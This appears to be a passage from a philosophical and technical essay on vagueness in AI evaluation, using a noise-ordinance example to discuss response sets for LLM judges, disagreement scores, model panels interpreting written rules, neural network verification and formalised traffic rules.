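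Careless labellers are fairly easy to detect because they also get clear cases wrong. If 4 per cent of the answers at 90 decibels are "not loud", carelessness probably produces a similar share of wrong answers at other volumes. So if 4 per cent of labellers call music at 62 decibels loud, that is poor evidence that 62 decibels is borderline.

Dong and colleagues describe work by Chen and Zhang (2023), who measured each person's own uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. Adding context reduced the uncertainty and discussion reduced the disagreement, but applying one remedy to everything tended to improve one and worsen the other. Dong and colleagues also cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. For many pairs of sentences, people kept disagreeing as the researchers collected more judgements and supplied more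 context. Absolute borderline cases should produce this pattern, since no further inquiry would settle them, but so would lasting differences in values.

Differences in values are the hardest cause of disagreement to separate from vagueness. A resident and a bar owner may agree that music at 70 decibels is borderline and still give different answers when they have to choose, because each resolves the doubt in her own favour. To find out whether they agree that the case is borderline, the engineer has to ask them that separately.

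### Asking for every reasonable answer

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied ratings where more than one answer could be reasonable. Companies often use one language model, the judge, to rate the outputs of another, and choose the judge by comparing its ratings with people's. Usually each rater must pick one answer, which is called forced choice. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every answer the rater thinks could reasonably apply. For "is this loud?", the possible sets are only "loud", only "not loud", or both.

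Forcing people to pick one answer loses information about who would accept both. In three groups of 100 people listening to music at 71.3 decibels, those who accept both answers split evenly between them when they have to pick one.

| Group | Accept only "loud" | Accept only "not loud" | Accept both | Pick "loud" if forced | Accept "loud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
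| Mixed | 35 | 35 | 30 | 50 | 65 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Each group splits evenly under forced choice. In the first, everyone thinks the answer is obvious, and half of them must be wrong or mean something different by "loud". In the last, everyone thinks both answers are reasonable. Collecting more forced-choice labels would not distinguish these groups. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers determine the response sets only if the task has a separate option for every set. A yes-or-no task therefore needs a third option, such as "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

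To connect the two kinds of answer, they use a number $\beta$. In the noise example, it is the probability that someone who picks "not loud" under forced choice would also accept "loud". If $p$ is the share who pick "loud", the share who accept it is

$$a = p+\beta(1-p)$$

In the mixed group, 50 people pick "not loud" and 15 of them also accept "loud", so $\beta$ is 0.3 and $a$ is 0.65.

This affects where the town should put its line. Suppose again that the network's score is the share of labellers who pick "loud". If the town wants to flag music that at least half of its residents could reasonably call loud, and $\beta$ is 0.3, the line falls from 71.3 decibels to about 69.5. If it wants to fine only when hardly anyone accepts "not loud", the line should be much higher. Guerdan and colleagues want the person who uses the ratings to make this choice, which the labellers make without anyone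 noticing under forced choice.

### Picking the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They asked each model for forced choices and for response sets, ten times per item. They then chose the best judge by various measures of agreement with people, and checked how well it filtered out bad content and estimated how common such content is.

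In the published version, which covers nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues report that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31 per cent worse than the one their method selects. An earlier version with eight models gives details for toxicity, using comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked second to last. When the models were measured against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's.

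The rankings changed because models differ in how they resolve doubt. When they rated the fluency of summaries, for example, their estimated $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Two judges can accept the same answers and still differ under forced choice, because one habitually says yes when in doubt and the other says no. The judge that shares people's habit then scores higher on forced-choice agreement.

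The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments, using a range of values for the human $\beta$ taken from their estimates for the models. The results therefore show how badly the usual method can go wrong, but not how often it does. Their remedy is to collect both kinds of answer for some of the items. Doing this for just 100 items gave results almost as good as having response sets for all of them.

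They also assume that $\beta$ is the same for every item in a task, which seems wrong for a vague word. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the formula implies that about 30 per cent of people would call music at 60 decibels "loud", though it clearly isn't. For "loud", $\beta$ should be high in the middle of the borderline range and close to 0 at clear cases. An engineer could check this by collecting response sets at several sound levels.

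### Response sets and clear-case compliance

Response sets let the engineer test clear-case compliance directly. She counts a verdict as wrong only if people do not accept it. If they accept only "loud" for music at 85 decibels, the network must flag it. If they accept both "loud" and "not loud" at 70, the network can flag the music or not. A simple forced-choice test would mark the network wrong at 70 whenever its answer differed from that of even a bare majority.

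The test does not cover admissible-line compliance, so the network that flags 65 decibels, passes 70 and flags 75 could still get full marks.

She also has to decide how many people must accept both answers before a level counts as borderline. Imagine five listeners who accept both answers over these ranges:

- 60 to 72 decibels
- 62 to 74
- 64 to 76
- 65 to 78
- 66 to 80

All five listeners accept both answers from 66 to 72 decibels, at least three do from 64 to 76, and at least one does from 60 to 80. The measured range is 6, 12 or 20 decibels wide, depending on how many listeners she requires to accept both answers. Asking more people would give a smoother curve but would not tell her which cutoff to use. This is a practical case of higher-order vagueness, and adding a "maybe" option doesn't remove it, because listeners can also be unsure when to choose "maybe".

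Some conclusions do not depend on her choice. The network's line at 71.3 decibels falls inside all three ranges, while a line at 65 falls outside only the narrowest. If the town needs a line that nobody can easily challenge, it can choose one that falls inside the range under every sensible way of measuring it.

### Uncertain people and divided groups

Dong and colleagues propose a score, called DELTA, for how much people disagree about what a written policy implies. Each rater answers two questions about a case: whether the policy permits it, and whether the policy prohibits it. A rater who says that the policy permits the case and does not prohibit it gets the value 1. One who says the opposite gets 0. One who says "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, gets 0.5. If $\bar{x}$ is the average value, the disagreement about that case is

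$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

This is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when the average is 0.5. The policy's score is the average of $d$ over all the cases.

This score splits exactly into two parts, one for doubt within each rater and one for differences between raters. If the listeners in the table above who accept both answers get the value 0.5, each of the three groups has a total disagreement of 1. That total comes entirely from differences in the divided group and entirely from doubt in the undecided group. In the mixed group, 0.3 comes from doubt and 0.7 from differences. If the disagreement comes from differences between people, a town may need to define its terms or negotiate between residents and bar owners. If it comes from doubt, the town can pick a line, since people already agree that either verdict is acceptable.

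Asking two questions also identifies cases that a policy doesn't address. Dong and colleagues give the example of a student who uses AI to quiz herself under a rule that students cannot use AI for their homework. The rule does not prohibit this, but some people may hesitate to say that the rule permits it, for reasons that have little to do with vagueness.

Dong and colleagues compared scores from simulated raters with scores from people for 20 university policies on speech. Thirty Americans, balanced by party, judged each policy on 20 real controversies. The rank correlation was 0.48, so a panel of models can roughly predict which policies will divide people, but it can't replace asking them. Models did much worse when asked directly how ambiguous a policy is. In a set of policies built to mislead, some of which sounded decisive but divided the raters, the models' direct ratings ranked the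 policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

The researchers also expected vaguer statements to get wider support, but they didn't find this in four public consultations, one on taxi apps in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. In a separate British experiment, vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" responses and did little to win over opponents. Vague wording may still help politicians reach agreement, but ordinary participants seem to like it less.

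### Panels of models that interpret rules

Models are much cheaper to question than people, so most large studies of disagreement about rules for AI use models as the interpreters. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) took 56 rules from the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and had five open models judge whether responses in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models' judgements were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was over 85 per cent.

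These figures don't simply measure vagueness, because people can disagree about a rule for other reasons. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with humanity's benefit. If someone asks for a pancake recipe and gets one, a strict reader could say that the response breaks the rule because it indicates no desire to benefit humanity, and a relaxed reader could say that it complies. They disagree about whether the rule demands anything here, rather than about a borderline case of "benefit". DELTA's two questions would help to detect such disagreements.

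Some of the disagreement may also come from the models. Equally accurate classifiers can give different answers because of chance differences in training, and a single model judge can rate the same text differently on repeated runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured this second inconsistency in *Rating Roulette* across several tasks that involve judging generated text. An engineer should therefore run each model several times before attributing a split between two models to the wording of a rule.

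In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement between models by generating over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph without caveats that promises the board a 50 per cent saving from a move to the cloud. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured or opposed each value. The answers diverged widely in more than 70,000 cases.

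Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. All five broke it in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of requests, and in 5.1 per cent of the requests on which they disagreed widely. The researchers conclude that disagreement is a sign of faults in the document, such as principles that contradict each other. This is plausible, because if five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that passes. But they designed the requests to set values against each other, so the study is better evidence about conflicts between principles than about borderline cases of a single word.

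The three models that checked compliance disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70 per cent of the time. Fleiss's kappa was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The results therefore depended heavily on how the researchers combined the verdicts. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed in 9.7 per cent of cases if a majority of checkers had to object, but in 49.4 per cent if one objection was enough. Reporting only the majority figure would hide most of the doubtful cases.

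In a 2026 study cited by Dong and colleagues, Clifford and others found a similar level of agreement when different models applied the same set of principles. The models agreed only 73 per cent of the time, and the researchers concluded that nobody can evaluate principles without considering who or what interprets them.

Zhang and colleagues also found requests on which very different answers all passed the check, and they treat this as a sign that the document gives too little guidance. On the permissive view, this leeway need not be a fault. Under a rule against loud music, a network that draws the line at 65 decibels and one that draws it at 75 would also both pass. The town may be content with that, but the leeway becomes a fault if the town needs everyone to get the same treatment.

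### Rewriting the rule or fixing the method

He et al. tried two ways to make interpreters agree, both based on legal practice. One was to clarify vague rules, as agencies do with statutes, and the other was to have interpreters follow conventions for reading them, as courts do.

The first way to reduce disagreement is to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under 12 different instructions for interpreting rules, to stand in for 12 interpreters. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which here is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. The rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" started with an average of 0.413, about what it would be if exactly one of the 12 interpreters dissented in every conversation. After a model reworded it to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average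 over 5,000 new conversations was 0.033. Disagreement fell by similar amounts for the other four rules they rewrote.

These results are less impressive than they look. The 12 interpreters were a single model with different instructions, and He and colleagues did not test the new wordings on the panel of five models. The rewriting also changed what some rules require. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, while the new version only forbids responses to promote or condone them. A recipe plainly meets the new requirement, though it does nothing to oppose torture. The new wording probably produces agreement largely because it makes thousands of irrelevant conversations easy to judge, while "cruelty" stays as vague as before. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen versions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but a company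 that wanted its models to speak out against torture would surely see one.

The same could happen with the noise rule. If the town replaced "loud" with either "at 80 decibels or more" or "at 62 decibels or more", interpreters with working meters would agree almost perfectly. We therefore can't conclude from a low disagreement score that the new rule is the one the town wanted. He and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intentions.

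The second way is to keep the rule's wording and tell every interpreter how to read it. The researchers gave the panel of five models 12 instructions, one at a time, such as to read the rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. For the five rules with the most disagreement, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models got no instruction. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule, and for some rules only a few instructions helped. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings.

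Telling interpreters of the noise rule to forbid only what is plainly loud would push them all towards 80 decibels, and telling them to forbid whatever might be loud would push them all towards 60. Either instruction would make verdicts more consistent by moving the line to an end of the range, where it misrepresents loudness most by the degree theorist's measure. Consistency helps a bar owner who wants to know what she may play, but the town should choose an instruction for its effects rather than for the entropy of the verdicts it produces.

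### Discretion that nobody records

When people rate responses to train a model, they exercise much the same discretion as judges do. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) defines this discretion as raters' latitude to decide which response is better. For example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. One response lists frightening possible illnesses, another advises seeing a doctor, and a third offers reassurance. Which is best depends on whether the rater cares most about accuracy, expert advice or calming the user, and the label records the rater's choice without the reason for it.

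They examined two widely used collections of human preferences and found that raters often used this discretion arbitrarily, sometimes choosing against the principles they were supposed to serve. Choosing against the principles resembles an error about a clear case, and the permissive view does not excuse it. They also found that reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and then guide a language model's training, can reproduce people's priorities closely, but the language models trained this way did not always share those priorities. An engineer who has measured how people resolve doubtful cases therefore still has to check how the finished model resolves them.

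Courts also build up precedents one case at a time, so others can review and correct them, whereas a trained model applies the same choice to millions of conversations at once.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a further loss, "ambiguity collapse", which happens when a model produces a single interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. They accept that a model often has to do this to be useful, but they worry that users treat its confident answer as final, and that nobody can appeal against it as they could against an official's decision. Social scientists who sort interview extracts by theme sometimes keep the awkward ones in a "miscellaneous" pile and use them later to improve their categories, but they have no such pile if a model assigns every extract to a theme.

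They also warn that an early interpretation can become fixed when people reuse a model's outputs as data. Suppose the town in the noise example stops asking residents and trains its next network on the old network's labels. Every recording at 71.2 decibels is labeled "not loud", and every recording at 71.3 is labeled "loud". The new data contain no disagreement, so anyone who looked for a borderline range in them would conclude that "loud" is perfectly precise. The engineer should therefore keep the individual human answers as well as the final labels.

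### Judging a series in order

A sorites argument moves through its cases in order, and Raffman's evidence of hysteresis suggests that the order affects people's answers. As music gets louder, a listener might first call it "loud" at 73 decibels. As the volume comes down, she might keep calling it "loud" until it drops below 69. She would then be applying the same rule to the same volumes between 69 and 73 decibels, but calling them "loud" only on the way down.

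This gives the engineer another way to look for borderline cases, without asking anyone which answers are reasonable. If a competent and attentive listener's answer about a level depends on where she started, that level is probably borderline for her. The method can miss borderline levels, since someone may always resolve the same doubt in the same way. The effect of the starting point is also a reason to play recordings in random order. The labels would put the line at 73 if every labeller heard the volume rise, and at 69 if every labeller heard it fall.

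The noise network classifies each recording separately, so its line is at 71.3 decibels in both directions. A language model whose input includes its earlier answers in the conversation might behave more like the listener. To compare such a model fairly with people, an engineer would have to give both the same recordings in the same order.

### What the findings imply for the theories

Every theory of vagueness can explain why people agree about music at 90 decibels and disagree at 70. The gradual rise in the share of people who say "loud" does not establish that truth comes in degrees, because 100 listeners who each had a sharp line at a different level would produce the same rise. Response sets, which record every answer a person accepts, can rule out this explanation if some listeners accept both "loud" and "not loud", since listeners with sharp lines never would.

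If people do accept both answers at 70 decibels, as seems likely, that gives some support to the permissive view as an account of how they use the word. Epistemicists can still reply that an answer may be reasonable but false, just as it can be reasonable to predict either result before a football match. This reply is available because Guerdan and colleagues ask which answers could reasonably apply, not which are true.

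DELTA's pair of questions is closer to the dispute between supervaluationists and subvaluationists. At 70 decibels, a supervaluationist would expect careful speakers to deny both "It is true that the music is loud" and "It is true that the music is not loud", while a subvaluationist would expect them to affirm both. Dong and colleagues' score is 0.5 in either case, so a researcher would have to look at the separate answers to tell these cases apart. The earlier experiments in which people said "both" about as readily as "neither" do not favour either side.

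Order effects fit best with Raffman's and Shapiro's theories, which predict that a competent speaker will stop at different places on different occasions. They count against the idea that each speaker consults one stable line. They do not refute epistemicism, which concerns the public meaning of "loud" rather than one listener's habits.

A more direct test would check Sorensen's claim that people withdraw a verdict when they learn that the case is borderline. Researchers could play music at 70 decibels, wait until a listener calls it loud, and then tell her that informed people accept either answer. If most listeners kept their verdict, they would be treating it as a permissible choice, like choosing between two accepted spellings of a word. If most withdrew it and said that the music might or might not be loud, that would support Sorensen against the permissive view that speakers are free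 to give either answer.

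## What a proof or a reading of the model's internals can establish

Surveys of listeners can suggest which recordings are clear cases, but testing a network on those recordings checks only finitely many inputs. A proof can cover infinitely many, but it needs an exact property to prove, and a rule against loud music does not specify one.

In a typical verification problem, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the task is to decide whether every input that meets one condition leads to an output that meets another. If $f$ is the network, the property has the form

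$$\forall x\;\bigl(P(x)\Rightarrow Q(f(x))\bigr)$$

Proofs of local robustness have this form, with $P$ restricting the input to a small region. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) expresses the conditions in linear real arithmetic, a logic that combines connectives such as "and" and "not" with linear expressions. To write a condition about loud sounds in this language, an engineer has to replace "loud" with a precise condition such as "at least 80 decibels".

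The usual method is to search for a counterexample, as Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) describe in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. The noise network's raw score for "loud" is $(x-71.3)/2$, and it flags music when this is 0 or more. A counterexample to the claim that it flags all music of 80 decibels or more would be a volume $x$ with $x\ge 80$ and $(x-71.3)/2<0$. No such number exists, so the claim is true. For a network that flags music only from 85 decibels, a solver would find a counterexample such as 82. Larger networks need an equation for every neuron. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could analyse networks about ten times larger than before, including those of a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions.

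*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a competition between tools for verifying neural networks. The competition compares the tools' speed and scalability on specifications in a standard format. A tool can win without anyone checking whether a specification captures the rule it came from.

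### Properties an engineer could prove

The most direct property to prove is that the network passes every sound level up to 60 decibels and flags every level from 80 up. If those figures correctly mark the clear cases, the proof shows that the network gets all of them right. The network could still flag 65 decibels, pass 70 and flag 75.

To exclude that, the engineer can prove monotonicity, which here means that if the network flags a sound, it also flags every louder one. Monotonicity proves little by itself, because a network that flags everything is monotonic, and so is one that flags nothing. Combined with the right verdicts on clear cases, it proves admissible-line compliance. A network that passes 60, flags 80 and never goes back to passing as the volume rises must have exactly one line, and that line must lie in the admissible range. (Watson, whose revised epistemicism scatters the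 loud levels across the borderline range, would have to reject this requirement.)

She can also prove agreement with a stipulated line, for example that the network flags a sound if and only if it reaches 71.3 decibels. This proves exact compliance if the town has amended its rule to "71.3 decibels", but only admissible-line compliance if the rule still uses the word "loud".

| What she proves | Compliance with the rule against loud music |
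|---|---|
| Right verdicts up to 60 and from 80 decibels | clear-case |
| Monotonicity alone | none |
| Right verdicts on clear cases, and monotonicity | admissible-line |
| Agreement with a stipulated line at 71.3 | admissible-line |

No row of the table gives exact compliance. Epistemicists think loudness begins at an exact decibel level, which the network's threshold could match by luck. If it did, a statement of the form "the network flags a sound if and only if it reaches $c$ decibels, and loudness begins at $c$" would be true, but nobody would know which value of $c$ makes it true.

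A network with several input features can be monotonic in volume and still treat genres differently. For example, it might flag hip-hop from 65 decibels and jazz from 75. This network would violate a fairness property given by Xie and colleagues, which requires a network to treat two inputs alike if they differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex or race. If genre is the sensitive feature, a hip-hop track and a jazz track at 70 decibels are a counterexample, because the network flags only the hip-hop track.

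This works only if genre is a separate input, which it isn't for a network that takes in raw air pressures. Even "at least 80 decibels" is harder to write for that network, because it means that the average of the squared pressures, in pascals, is at least 0.04, and linear arithmetic doesn't allow variables to be squared.

### Specification networks

Sound level at least has a formula. Nobody can write one for "stop sign" in terms of pixels, because signs vary in position, shape, angle and colour. Xie and colleagues point out that if anyone could, there would be no need for machine learning. They propose to use a second network, the specification network, which learns only to recognise stop signs. If $g$ is that network and $f$ is the one that drives the car, the property to prove is

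$$g(x)=\text{yes}\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=\text{decelerate}$$

A solver can handle this because both networks consist of arithmetic. The researchers recommend training them on different data so that they do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish specification networks for everyone to use.

They tried the idea on handwritten digits and ten kinds of German traffic sign, using tiny networks whose hidden layers had at most 35 neurons. For the signs, the solver always proved that when the specification network detected a given sign, the main network classified the image as that sign. For the digits, the solver found a counterexample every time except once, when it ran out of time. They also trained pairs of networks on the same task and found that no pair's outputs always agreed to within a small tolerance.

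Some of these disagreements may concern meaningless images, since the properties covered every possible input. When the researchers checked a different property over all inputs, the counterexamples often looked like random noise. They got more realistic ones by adding an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which it does poorly when the input is unlike its training data. They counted an image as realistic if its reproduction error was below a chosen threshold. Since "realistic" is also vague, the threshold adds another stipulated boundary to the proof.

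A proof with a specification network compares two learned lines but doesn't show that either matches the meaning of the word. Suppose a specification network for "loud" has its line at 73 decibels. The engineer can prove that the noise network flags everything the specification network flags, because the noise network's line is lower, at 71.3. If the specification network's line were at 70, the proof would fail at 71 decibels, and the counterexample would not show which network was wrong. If both lines were at 85, the proof would succeed even though neither network would flag music at 82. It would also succeed if the specification network never flagged anything. Xie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the specification network "decides" the class of an image in place of the actual label.

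Specification networks seem most useful for clear cases. If people have good reason to think that $g$ flags only clearly loud music, a proof that $f$ flags everything $g$ flags covers more clear cases than anyone could list. The proof does not cover any clear cases that $g$ misses.

### A traffic rule made exact

Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a safe distance is one that lets a driver avoid a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop. The convention gives no figure. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff derived one in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (2016), using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

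They assumed that both vehicles brake as hard as they can and that the one behind reacts instantly. A vehicle with speed $v$ and deceleration $b$ stops after $v^2/2b$ metres. Writing $e$ for the vehicle behind and $o$ for the one in front, the gap must usually exceed the difference between their stopping distances:

$$\frac{v_e^2}{2b_e}-\frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}$$

This is not always enough. Suppose the vehicle behind is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the one in front is travelling at 25 and brakes at 5. They need 56.25 and 62.5 metres to stop, so the formula gives a negative number and any gap seems safe. But the vehicle behind starts out faster and could hit the other while both are still moving. In such cases the gap must exceed

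$$\frac{(v_e-v_o)^2}{2(b_e-b_o)}$$

which here is about 4.2 metres. Rizaldi and colleagues proved that their checker, which selects the right formula for each case, accepts a gap if and only if no collision occurs in their model.

The proof is correct, but the line it draws between safe and unsafe distances can be absurd. If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) and brake equally well, the checker accepts any gap above zero. A driver ten centimetres behind another car would satisfy it, and would crash if she reacted a hundredth of a second late. For human drivers this is a clear case of an unsafe distance, so an exact and fully proved definition can fail even clear-case compliance. The researchers had autonomous vehicles in mind and assumed that these react almost instantly. But they tried the checker on 3.9 million observations of ordinary traffic on US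 Highway 101, and it classified 99.74 per cent of them as safe.

*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, a follow-up by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), allows for a reaction time $\delta$, which adds $v_e\delta$ to the usual formula. With a reaction time of one second, the line for the two equal cars moves from 0 to 30 metres. Isabelle accepts both proofs, because each conclusion follows from its own assumptions. Deciding which assumptions fit the rule takes knowledge of law and driving. German law sets no fixed distance but requires enough room for the following vehicle to stop in time, which depends on the road surface, the speeds and, for human drivers, the response time.

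The follow-up separates codification, which puts a rule into logical form, from concretisation, which gives its predicates exact meanings. One German rule requires an overtaking driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues concretised this as starting to merge exactly when there is enough room. A simulated car broke this version of the rule because at some moments it had enough room and was not starting to merge. It complied when they required only that it not merge too early. The first version ruled out the moment's delay that "as soon as possible" surely allows in ordinary use.

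Concretisation settles the borderline cases, so most of the vagueness is gone before the proof begins. "Safe distance" is easier to concretise than "loud" because its purpose, avoiding collisions, largely determines which distances count as safe. A town that forbids loud music so that residents can sleep could try the same approach by measuring which levels wake people, but it would then have to decide how many people the music may wake.

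### Open texture in verified law

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) build this limit into a design for legal AI. A language model translates legal texts into a formal language, and a separate program checks the result. For what they call bound determinations, such as deadlines and tax computations, the system proves the answer. For questions with open texture, such as whether a measure is proportionate, it proves only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps follow from one another. With the noise rule, it could prove that a fine follows if the music was loud and no exemption applied, but not that the music was loud.

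Their formal language extends Catala, a programming language that represents a statute as general rules with exceptions. If two exceptions apply, the program reports a conflict, and if nothing applies, it reports a gap. These checks do not detect a badly placed line, because a program that translates "loud" as "at least 85 decibels" has no conflicts or gaps. The checker could reject it only if someone had also entered clear cases as constraints, for example that music at 82 decibels is loud. Heydari and Leowald cite a study in which 88.8 per cent of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law had valid syntax, but valid syntax is no evidence that a translation has the right meaning.

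They expect precedent to narrow what the law leaves open, drawing on the philosopher John Horty's idea that each decision ranks reasons. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must then hold that a motorised scooter that is dangerous for the same reason is also a vehicle, but it must not hold that a child's tricycle, which is only for fun, is one. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, so the court may decide either way.

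Ranking reasons could help with rules that depend on several features, where earlier decisions about decibels alone would not help. But "fast enough to endanger pedestrians" is also vague, so a court has to decide whether a slow scooter meets that description before it can apply the ranking.

### Clear cases without a clear edge

Anyone proving something about clear cases has to specify where they end. In the noise example they end at exactly 60 and 80 decibels, but only by stipulation. In ordinary use, "clearly loud" has its own sorites. If music at 90 decibels is clearly loud, it seems that music at 89.9 must be too, and so on down. This makes higher-order vagueness a practical problem for verification.

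Some philosophers consider higher-order vagueness an illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they point out that people never talk about "borderline borderline cases". Defenders reply that people also avoid saying "million million", which is confusing but meaningful. Raffman thinks speakers never have to call a case borderline, and has some evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If she is right, competent listeners could disagree about which recordings are borderline without any being mistaken, and a larger survey would not make them agree.

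In the logic of *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (2004), something that is definitely red is also definitely definitely red, so repeating "definitely" adds nothing. It is more informative to ask whether a particular person would definitely report that the thing is definitely red. An engineer can test this by playing a recording to the same listener several times and treating it as clear only if the listener calls it clear every time.

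She can also use a safety margin, so she doesn't need to know exactly where the clear cases end. Suppose she estimates that they end at 60 and 80 decibels, and that each figure could be off by up to 5. A lenient test requires the network to pass everything up to 55 and flag everything from 85. Any network that fails it gets a clear case wrong. A strict test requires the network to pass everything up to 65 and flag everything from 75. Any network that meets it gets every clear case right, wherever the edges lie within her margin.

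The noise network meets the strict test, so she can prove that it complies on the clear cases without knowing exactly where they end. A network with its line at 63 decibels meets the lenient test but fails the strict one, so she can't tell whether it complies. A wider margin protects against larger mistakes about where the clear cases end, but it leaves more networks undecided. With a margin of 9 decibels, the noise network would fail the strict test, which would require it to flag music at 71 decibels.

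Rizaldi and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they allowed for measurement error in the highway data. Their checker certified 99.05 per cent of the observations as safe with the smallest margin and 90.92 per cent with the largest. A gap that the checker did not certify could be either safe or unsafe.

The size of the margin is still a matter of judgement, because "could be wrong by up to 5 decibels" is also vague. The engineer cannot solve this by requiring that clear cases be clearly clear, and so on without end, because no level, however high, would meet every requirement. On Williamson's account, with a cut-off at 68.2 decibels and a constant margin of 2, each added "someone knows that" raises the required level by 2 decibels, so music at 90 decibels passes ten repetitions and fails the eleventh. She has to stop somewhere, and it is reasonable to stop at a margin that no informed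 person disputes.

### Reading the line from the weights

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside networks. The noise network is simple enough to read directly. It multiplies the level by 0.5, subtracts 35.65 and flags the music if the result is 0 or more, so the line is at exactly 35.65 / 0.5 = 71.3 decibels. Eight trials had already located it to within a tenth of a decibel, and Tabach likewise measured how a language model handles "slightly" without looking inside it. But the weights also show that the network has only one line, which was an assumption in the trials.

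None of this shows where the boundary of the word "loud" lies, if it has one. An epistemicist would still not know whether loudness begins at 68.2 decibels or somewhere else, because the weights contain no evidence about this beyond what the labels contained. Even the kind of explanation that Kerr and Scharp hoped for would not settle the question.

A supervaluationist thinks there was no hidden fact to find, so only a decision about the rule could settle whether the network matches it. A degree theorist still needs to know how the degree of loudness rises before she can say how badly the network's sharp line misrepresents it. On the permissive view, the line's location is acceptable, and the open questions are who approved it, why, and whether it will stay there.

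Retraining can move the network's boundary for "loud" without changing what the word means. If people become stricter about noise over the years, the meaning may shift while the weights stay the same, and someone who checked only the weights would not notice.

### Whether models represent "neither"

If a language model applies the rule, a supervaluationist might hope that it treats borderline statements as neither true nor false. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar, using examples with plural nouns rather than vagueness. If three of five patients improved after taking a drug, neither "the patients improved" nor "the patients didn't improve" is true. Adults often judge both sentences to be neither completely true nor completely false.

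The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, made ten items from each, and gave all 1,000 to seven open-weight models, which had to answer "true", "false" or "neither". The models were almost always right about sentences with "all", and about groups whose members were all alike. For mixed groups, they answered "neither" to both the sentence and its negation in only 5 per cent of scenarios on average. The best model, Gemma 2, did so in 15 per cent. Overall, the models answered "false" to the negated sentence 84 per cent of the time.

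When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models usually turned "the patients improved" into "all the patients improved" and then called it false because some had not. No model then recognised the gap in more than 3 per cent of scenarios. Stating the linguistic rule in the prompt raised Yi-1.5's recognition of the gap from 1 to 56 per cent of scenarios, but it made Llama 3.1 call both sentences false in 99 per cent, up from 54.

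A model with this habit might answer that "the music is loud" is false at 70 decibels, a borderline case, which would mislead the town into thinking that the music is not loud. However, Nakshbandi and colleagues did not test vague words, and their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and were at least about two years old. They also tested the models' answers to prompts, not their internals, despite the word "represent" in the study's subtitle. A model could distinguish the gap internally and still answer "false" because of how it learned to use the three labels.

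*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to sort statements into true, false and neither. Here "neither" means that the model has too little support for either the statement or its negation. A model with no information about the volume next door lacks support for "the music is loud" even if the music is at 90 decibels and clearly loud. But a model that knows the music is at exactly 70 decibels lacks no relevant fact about the sound.

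To look for a representation of borderline status, researchers would have to compare borderline cases with cases of ordinary ignorance. A probe that gave both the same label would not be distinguishing the two. Even if researchers found a separate signal for borderline cases, an epistemicist could say that the model had learned when people hesitate, and a supervaluationist could say that it had learned which statements lack a truth value.

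### Models that learned different rules

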